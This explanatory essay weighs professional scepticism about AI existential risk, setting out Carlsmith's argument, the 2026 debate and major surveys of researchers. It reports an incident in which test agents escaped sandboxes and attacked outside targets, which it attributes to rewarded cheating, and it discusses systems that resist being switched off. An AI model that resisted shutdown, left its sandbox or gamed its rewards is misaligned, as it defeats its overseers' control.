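# Doubts among professionals about existential risk from AI, and how to weigh them in an organisation's decisions

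## What the claim says and which decisions it bears on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction, or to a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Some computer scientists, philosophers and heads of large AI companies think the chance is high enough to justify action now. Many people who build, study or use AI for a living doubt this, some because they think the chance is tiny and others for reasons mostly unrelated to its size. Organisations have to buy, build, insure, fund or regulate AI while the argument goes on.

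### The terms

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that critics and worried researchers both treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as near synonyms. Forecasters usually define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Humanity could recover from a catastrophe, so estimates of its probability are higher than those for extinction. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. Anything smaller than a catastrophe, however expensive, is a harm event.

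Swoboda and colleagues would restrict "existential" to extinction, since most of the public argument is about that. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the philosopher Toby Ord's wider definition, which counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The wider definition has the advantage of including a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control to machines, which is the outcome Carlsmith's own argument leads to.

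The informal term p(doom) means one person's probability of an existential outcome from AI. Two people who quote a p(doom) may have different outcomes and dates in mind, so the number is hard to interpret on its own. Carlsmith defined his estimate more carefully than most. His figure of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022, covers one route to disaster and the period up to 2070.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary a good deal, and forecasters who use a loose definition will expect AGI years earlier than those who use a strict one. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people in nearly every field of thought.

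Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both when a model obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack. The ambiguity about whose intentions count is real, but it causes fewer problems if "misuse" refers to a person directing the system to do harm and "misalignment" refers only to a system pursuing something neither its maker nor its user wanted.

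Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, a system can't finish its task, whatever it is, if someone switches the system off. Researchers worried about existential risk use the thesis to explain why a system without malice might still resist correction.

### A chain of four links

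The argument for existential risk needs four things to happen:

1. Developers build very capable AI systems.
2. Some of these systems pursue aims nobody intended, or people misuse them.
3. The systems, or the people misusing them, gain enough power to do irreversible harm.
4. Everyone else fails to stop them in time.

Carlsmith's version has six premises and is stricter about each. For the first link, he requires systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering and persuasion. They must also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He then argues that developers will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that a safe one will be much harder to build than an unsafe one that still looks attractive to deploy. His fourth premise is that some deployed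 systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The argument still needs the fifth premise, that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and the sixth, that this would be an existential catastrophe.

Misuse involves the same links in a different way. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed an AI system for designing medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones. A small group with a comparable tool for pathogens would not need AGI to cause mass death. But mass death falls far short of extinction. The Breakthrough Journal essay cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Such a war could still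 kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions.

Each probability in the chain has to assume that the earlier links have held, and multiplying all four gives the probability of reaching the outcome by that route. If, for illustration, the probabilities are 90%, 40%, 20% and 30%, the product is about 2%. Someone who thinks very capable systems are much less likely, and puts the first link at 50%, gets about 1%. Someone who keeps the first link at 90% but raises the third from 20% to 60% gets more than 6%. People can therefore agree about every benchmark result of the past year and still differ widely on the risk, or disagree about AGI and reach similar estimates.

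A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 is therefore a claim about the first link only. It can still bear on the other links, but that takes a further argument about how. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives one such argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. If he is right, faster progress at the first link also weakens the fourth, because people have less time to notice trouble and respond.

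The same care helps with news. In late November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power. That is evidence about capability, while the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026 bears on the second link. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blames such episodes on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run systems they do not yet trust, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. He may well be right about how the agents got out, but that does not explain why they attacked anyone. The Breakthrough Journal essayists attribute the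 attacks to training that had rewarded undetected cheating. They mean this as a deflationary account, with no volition in it, but a system that learns from its rewards to do what its trainers did not want is a fair description of misalignment.

### Three kinds of doubt

Scepticism about existential risk comes in at least three forms, and an answer to one is often no answer to the others.

Some people think the risk is very small. LeCun told Fortune at the start of October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Anyone who holds this view must think that at least one link is very weak, and it is reasonable to ask which. LeCun does worry about other risks from AI, and TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger.

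Others think that nobody can know the size of the risk. There are no past AI takeovers from which to compute a rate, and Carlsmith himself calls his estimate highly unstable. Swoboda and colleagues observe that LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about the danger, differ so widely that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. This doubt counts as much against a confident zero as against a confident 50%, and people who use it only in one direction have moved to the first position without saying so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects the picture of a dice roll with fixed odds, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. A forecaster therefore has to predict those choices too.

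The remaining doubt is about priorities. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch want attention on harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation, biased outputs and lost privacy. Someone can hold this view and still think the existential risk is considerable, for instance if they believe money spent on present harms does more good per dollar. Many critics hold this view and also doubt the risk itself. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that it drew attention from more important matters. Evidence that AI research and policy can address both present harms and existential risk would answer her second point but not her first.

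Doubts about motive are a separate matter. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, told AI companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". If he is right, a chief executive's warning should carry less weight as testimony, but the four links are no weaker.

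### Practitioners and what they can see

A practitioner is someone whose job is to research, build, deploy, secure or manage AI systems. Practitioners differ in what they know and in what might bias them. Academic researchers know the methods and can criticise freely, but most work with models that companies have already released. Engineers at the leading companies see systems months before release, but they hold shares in their employers, and people who find the work frightening may never apply. Safety researchers deliberately provoke failures, so they know the failures best but may overestimate how common they are. Security staff know how containment breaks in practice and how attackers behave. Managers who have put AI into a claims department or a hospital know how it performs with real customers and bad data, which laboratory staff often do not, but they have had little reason to think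 about an AI takeover.

None of them has seen the third or fourth link happen. A machine-learning engineer's training helps less in judging those links than the first two, and a historian of arms control or a specialist in pandemics may have as much to contribute.

Job titles don't predict opinions either. LeCun and David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, both come from academic AI research, but Krueger wants frontier development to stop immediately and indefinitely. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that capabilities accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. The number of signatures shows that worry is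 common inside the companies, but not what share of employees are worried, because those who disagreed had no equivalent statement to sign.

### The public dispute since 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that named "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, among the signatories, along with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement contains no probability, date or mechanism, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. Within weeks, Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and now warned of its dangers, and a Nature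 editorial objected that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion of regulation.

The company heads kept building for three years. Amodei now says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers by studying them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was warning of civilisation-level damage. On 12 September he called for the industry to slow its capability gains, citing AI's growing role in building AI and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in that incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By Carlsmith's measure that would be a harm event too small to meet even the fourth premise,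 though Amodei expected the scale to grow from there. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and pace, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed on the need for a slower pace. In a 2015 essay, Altman had already called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, which also reports that Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".

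The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and on 30 November their leaders made new proposals. Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. He still opposes a halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Anthropic had listed on the stock market two weeks earlier, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, even though rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, which counts against a cynical reading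 of the warnings as advertising for a powerful product. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies, not start-ups, can afford to follow. By early December Congress had passed no new law, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report.

### The decisions at stake

For an organisation that only adopts AI, such as a bank or a hospital, the existential question matters less than it first appears, because one more customer barely changes the odds of extinction. Harm events matter a great deal to it, and so do the side effects of the dispute. A supplier may pause a model or delay its successor, and new rules may add fixed costs, which Sacks argues would fall hardest on small custom models within companies.

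Builders are in a different position, because their work is the first link and their training methods affect the second. Caution also has drawbacks for them. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

An insurer has no reason to price extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. But even an insurer who thinks p(doom) is nonsense needs to assess the risk of a large event that harms thousands of policyholders on the same day, such as Amodei's botnet.

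Funders of research face the question of priorities most directly, since a grant for alignment work uses money that could have gone to malaria or to the study of biased algorithms. They need to know both how large the risk is and how much a given sum would reduce it. The money would not reduce the risk at all if the odds are already fixed, but it might reduce it a lot if Amodei is right that choices determine the odds.

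Regulators can act on the fourth link for everyone, including companies that don't want to be stopped, so their mistakes are correspondingly large. A needless moratorium would delay medicines and give an advantage to countries that ignored it. But a government that waits for proof of the third link may get it too late to act.

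## Reading the surveys of professional opinion

A survey, unlike an open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier*, can show what share of a group holds a view. How useful that figure is to an organisation depends on whom the surveyors invited, who answered, what they were asked, and when. News reports tend to leave out most of this, which makes two large surveys of AI researchers look contradictory.

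### Two results that seem to conflict

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as human extinction, and that 38% of respondents gave them at least a 10% chance.

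*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a similar population, which a team at University College London ran between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The team presents this result as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative risks.

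A sceptical manager could correctly quote the London figure and a worried one the AI Impacts figure, but the two percentages measure different things. The London figure of 3.4% is a share of people, while the AI Impacts figure of 5% is a probability, and half of the respondents gave that number or a higher one.

The AI Impacts result can't be worked out from the London team's result, or the other way round. Suppose that 100 researchers each see a 5% chance that AI ends civilisation, and each think that AI is already filling the internet with falsehoods. AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and the London team would report that nobody named existential risk. If three of the 100 were instead certain that AI would end civilisation and the other 97 thought it impossible, the London figure would be 3% and the AI Impacts median would be zero.

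The AI Impacts data contain both attitudes in the same sample. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came top, and 86% said it deserves substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh in the ranking by extreme concern. Respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half rated this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

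So the London result is evidence about priorities, and the AI Impacts result is evidence about how large researchers think the risk is. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. A question with room for one worry can't support that, and another answer in the same survey counts against it: 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. (The survey left AGI undefined, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind.)

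### How the London team sorted the answers

The 3.4% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They read each answer and gave it up to three of 51 codes. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that they did most of this by hand after automated methods gave disappointing results, and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

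Several of those categories are close to existential risk. "Alignment and control" made up 4.0% of answers, "advanced AI" 2.0%, unspecified worries about "safety" 1.6% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. One answer in the "disempowerment" category was "Eventual disempowerment of humans as the agency, capability, and generality of AI systems increases". Permanent and severe disempowerment is also an existential risk, and AI Impacts would have counted it as one.

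Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment add up to 8.4%. The true share of people with at least one of those worries may be smaller, because the sum counts an answer with two codes twice, but it can't be below 4.0%. Including "advanced AI" and "safety" raises the maximum to 12%, though some people under those two headings may not have had anything existential in mind. Combining related codes also strengthens the other side's case, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

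Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure leaves out a larger group worried about control or alignment, though her title answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". The figure may not support that conclusion, because when people can name only one worry and must choose among dozens, every worry gets a small share. Bias had 4.5%, privacy 4.0% and environmental harm 1.3%, yet hardly anyone would conclude from this that AI researchers are unconcerned about bias or privacy.

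The survey does contain better evidence of scepticism. About 5% of respondents named hype as their main worry, and another 5% named the public's misunderstanding of AI. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable, compared with 2% of those who did. For existential risk or alignment, the figures were 1% and 5%. The AI Impacts sample also included doubters. About 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, and 42% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%.

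### Who answered and who stayed away

The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 of the 99,516 people invited). Of these, 5,318 finished, and the analysis used 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the invitations. Only 3.7% of those invited answered the worry question. The 15% usually cited for AI Impacts also counts everyone who answered any question, and 14% reached the last one. By either count, AI Impacts had the higher response rate. It paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders, while the London team offered nothing.

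A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who did not respond think differently from those who did. The obvious concern about the AI Impacts surveys is that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, responds to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

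That last fact is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the result, but it also makes the result less valuable. If people who have hardly thought about a subject give the same number as everyone else, their expertise probably had little influence on the number. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so more thought did not remove the worry, but some of them presumably thought about it a lot because they were worried.

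Sceptics who refuse to take part are a harder problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined. AI Impacts asked non-respondents to the 2024 survey for their reasons, and two of the dozen who replied objected to the consequences they expected such research to have. Grace suggests that people who refuse for this kind of reason might make up 10% of non-respondents, and probably fewer.

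In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. If all the principled refusers would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the median drops below 5% once refusers exceed about 16% of non-respondents, or one in six. If refusers are 10% of non-respondents, the median is still 5%. Two out of twelve is also one in six, so the margin is thinner than Grace implies, although twelve people are far too few to settle the matter. The median would fall to zero only if at least a quarter of non-respondents were refusers who would all have answered zero.

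AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of people who did not answer. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with first degrees from Asia took part somewhat less than average and gave higher risk estimates. The London paper reports no such comparison, though O'Donovan and colleagues concede that people who choose to answer a survey like theirs are unlikely to be typical. Grace also complained that the London team had not been open about how it chose its population. The team has since explained, in its paper of March 2026, that it drew names at random from researchers with papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a public archive of preprints.

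### The dispute over framing

Dietterich liked some of the questions in the AI Impacts survey, but objected that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The survey defined this as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Not every researcher accepts that anyone will build such machines, and an estimate of what would follow from them doesn't measure how likely they are to arrive. Dietterich wanted researchers to analyse each risk carefully, and doubted that most people filling in a survey do so.

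Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The London team objects more broadly to treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. It says that asking them for probabilities hides their uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

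Dietterich is right about the question behind the 38%, which everyone received. But respondents also got one of three further questions, and none of those told them to assume anything:

- the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (median 5%);
- the chance that people's inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome (median 10%);
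- the chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years (median 5%).

Removing the assumption did not lower the figure, so the assumption alone does not explain the result. However, respondents had already answered questions about high-level machine intelligence and may still have had it in mind.

Another problem is that the answers to the two questions are inconsistent as a group. The second question asked about AI destroying humanity because people can't control it. This is one way for AI advances to destroy humanity, the event in the first question, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. No individual contradicted himself, because Grace and colleagues had randomly assigned the two questions to different people. Describing a particular route to disaster seems to have made disaster easier to imagine.

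Other questions in the survey were just as sensitive. Respondents gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues report these inconsistencies themselves and warn that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth. The difference between 5% and 10% should therefore carry no weight in a decision. (The form in which people must give their answer can make a far bigger difference, which matters most for judging a stated probability of catastrophe.)

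Van Erven's point about mechanism is also a good one. A respondent thinking of an AI takeover and another thinking of an engineered pandemic would both type "5", but an organisation would prepare for the two differently. In AI Impacts' reply to critics, Grace admits a related weakness: the wording covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and some evidence suggests that extinction accounts for only a small part of what respondents had in mind. The usual headline, "a 5% chance of human extinction", therefore misquotes the survey.

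The London criticism is weaker. The survey did offer other ways of expressing concern, including the eleven scenarios and a space for adding another, which 115 people used. Grace argues that the survey disproves what people had often assumed, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. Her argument requires only that the estimates be sincere, since she does not claim that researchers can predict the future.

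Critics also point to the research's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American connects AI Impacts' funders with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Funders with an interest in extinction risk probably do affect which questions a survey contains, but that is very different from affecting the answers. The London researchers also had expectations, and their paper criticises AI safety research for neglecting immediate harms. In both cases, readers can judge from the published wording of the questions how much the sponsors' or authors' interests could have mattered.

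### Evidence from other groups

Several other surveys are cited in arguments about existential risk although they were about something else. The AAAI's survey of 475 people is mostly cited for the finding that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues mention it as an example of a survey in which scientists reflected on their own field. The finding bears on the first step in the argument for existential risk, and only on one way that step could happen. Someone can doubt that larger versions of today's models will be enough and still expect a new method to succeed. The 51% in the London survey who thought AGI inevitable were not asked how or when it would arrive, so the two results are compatible.

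Bao and colleagues (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive about AI, compared with 4.4% of the public. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts also found them more optimistic than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation. Neither result is an estimate of the probability of extinction, but they make it hard to sort the profession into enthusiasts and doomsayers.

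Two earlier surveys came closer to the question. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences, in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, 36% of computational linguistics researchers surveyed agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The other 64% disagreed, even though the statement claimed only that such a catastrophe was plausible.

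The newest evidence on security professionals comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people through professional networks and personal recommendations, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government. Many make AI policy rather than build or run AI systems. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

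The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, a spread wide enough to suggest that people understood "outside human control" differently. The phrase could cover anything from an AI agent that escapes a test environment for a weekend to a permanent takeover. Estimates were lower when the question named a death toll. About a quarter of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused disaster that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. A toll of 10 million would be far short of extinction, which most respondents gave less than a 1% chance of happening within fifty years.

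According to the survey's foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a usable answer to both questions, or about 34 people, which is fewer than a third of the sample. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers, which does not show that they think the risk exceeds the level they find acceptable.

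People who work on existential risk full-time give much higher probabilities. In February 2026, 59 leaders in that field who were due to attend a summit gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people because they work on these dangers, and few people choose that work if they think the danger is negligible, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. The question also did not mention AI, so respondents could include other risks, such as nuclear war.

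The same 59 people slightly favoured giving fewer resources to countering takeover by misaligned AI, and strongly favoured giving more to countering people who use AI to seize power. The preference for less work on misaligned AI came mainly from those who expected AGI later. So even very high estimates of existential risk are not enough to decide where additional funding should go.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What it asked | Main result |
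|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues; 15% of those contacted | October 2023 | Chance of extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment (three wordings) | Medians of 5%, 10% and 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, University College London | 4,260 authors of AI preprints; 4.3% of those invited | June–July 2024 | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3.4% existential risk; 4.0% alignment and control |
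| AAAI | 475 respondents | Published 2025 | Whether scaling current approaches will produce AGI | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 AI scientists; about 8% response | Published 2025 | Perceived risks and benefits of AI | 40.9% see both as high |
| Pew Research Center | 1,013 AI experts | Published 2025 | Effects of AI on society; regulation | More optimistic than the public; both want more regulation |
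| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Institute for Security and Technology | 111 US national security specialists; 32% of those invited | April–July 2026 | Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years; chance of extinction within fifty | Median 33%; most below 1% |
| Summit attendees | 59 leaders in existential-risk work | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |

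### People and dates the surveys miss

The largest gap in these surveys is ordinary engineers and managers. AI Impacts and the London team both found people through their publications. Someone who maintains a bank's fraud-detection model, or who decides whether a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, has usually published nothing and so would not have been invited. The surveys therefore don't support claims about what "the industry" or "people who actually work with AI" believe about extinction.

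In the London data, researchers at companies were more likely than other respondents to say that the public worries too much about AI, and 7% of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of the others. This is weak evidence that engineers who do not publish may also be more sceptical than academics. But Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in companies and universities, and the company respondents write papers, so they may not be representative of engineers who do not.

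The AI Impacts sample also has few specialists in the social effects of AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation, as she ignores most requests for work from strangers. She suspects that busy senior people do this more often, so that junior researchers are over-represented. Among those who did answer, seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so the possible over-representation of junior researchers is less worrying than the omission of the ethics conferences.

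Language and geography limit the evidence too. The London survey was available only in English, and of the respondents who said which country they worked in, only 8% named China. The national security sample was entirely American.

A survey's age may matter more than any of this, because opinion can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts' respondents brought forward by 13 years the date at which they expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. Their mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes fell over the same period, from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. Researchers' estimates of the risk did not rise when they came to expect powerful AI sooner, so faster progress since then has not necessarily raised them.

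Both large surveys came well before the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026. Even the national security survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI published its account of it. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". The 5% quoted above is from 2023, and anyone using it in a board paper should first look for the 2024 figure.

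None of these surveys shows what an organisation's own staff think, but the organisation can easily ask them. It should ask separately about probability (how likely is a stated outcome by a stated date?) and priority (which AI risk should the organisation spend its next pound on?). Staff should be able to answer anonymously, and the reported results should include the number who declined. The form should also ask for reasons, as Field's survey of objections did but most of the surveys above did not.

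## Identifying the objections and the reasons behind them

Two people can both call the existential risk from AI exaggerated for very different reasons. One may expect AGI around 2090, while the other expects it by 2030 but thinks someone could simply switch it off. News of faster progress should trouble the first person, but the second already expects it. An organisation that wants to weigh professional doubt therefore needs to know which objections people hold and, as far as possible, why they hold them.

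Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put nine statements about AI risk to 111 people who work in machine learning or have trained in it. The survey is small, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, cites it.

### How Field chose the statements

Earlier collections of objections showed what sceptics say, but not how many of them say it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted about 35 objections into six categories:

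- priorities (present harms matter more);
- technical matters (an AI without a body can't hurt anyone);
- safety research itself (nobody can do it before superintelligence exists);
- ethics (smarter beings deserve to win);
- bias (talk of danger threatens research funding);
- a miscellaneous remainder.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, according to Field. He compares the people he classifies to climate change deniers, and his classification sometimes reflects this. For example, he lists the claim that most AI researchers are not worried under "biased objections", even though it is a factual claim that can be checked against surveys.

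His distinction between priorities and technical matters is more useful. Someone who says that AGI is too far off to deserve attention is judging what to do now, while someone who says that people can always switch a system off is predicting how it will behave. Field kept those two categories and put everything else under "other".

The statements came from interviews in February and March 2022, in which Vael Gates presented standard arguments for existential risk to 97 AI researchers and asked for their reactions. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counter-arguments, and rewrote the top nine as statements that respondents could agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. Some of the nine express doubt and others worry, so that the list would not push respondents in one direction.

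Gates held the interviews before ChatGPT came out, so objections that have become common since, such as the accusation that large companies use fear to win favourable rules, were unlikely to make the list. The nine statements also omit a common reply from the interviews, that developers will test their systems and fix such problems as part of their normal work.

### What the respondents agreed with

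Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% responded. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. For eight of the statements, the table gives the share of respondents who agreed before they had read anything, and each group's mean answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

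| Statement | Agree | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
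| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

None of the four main objections (the top four rows) has majority support. The most popular is also the vaguest, because "overstated" leaves unclear who is overstating the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could fairly call Yampolskiy's 99% estimate overstated and still want a large safety budget.

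Among respondents, 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. A manager who hears an engineer call the danger exaggerated should not assume that the engineer would cut safety work, since only 17% of respondents thought such work often wastes time.

The most widespread doubt may be whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Only 27% of respondents thought they can, and the average answer was on the side of disagreement. The AAAI survey had a similar result on scaling up current approaches. This doubt probably contributes to the objection that AGI is too far away, because people who think the field still lacks a basic discovery have reason to expect a long wait.

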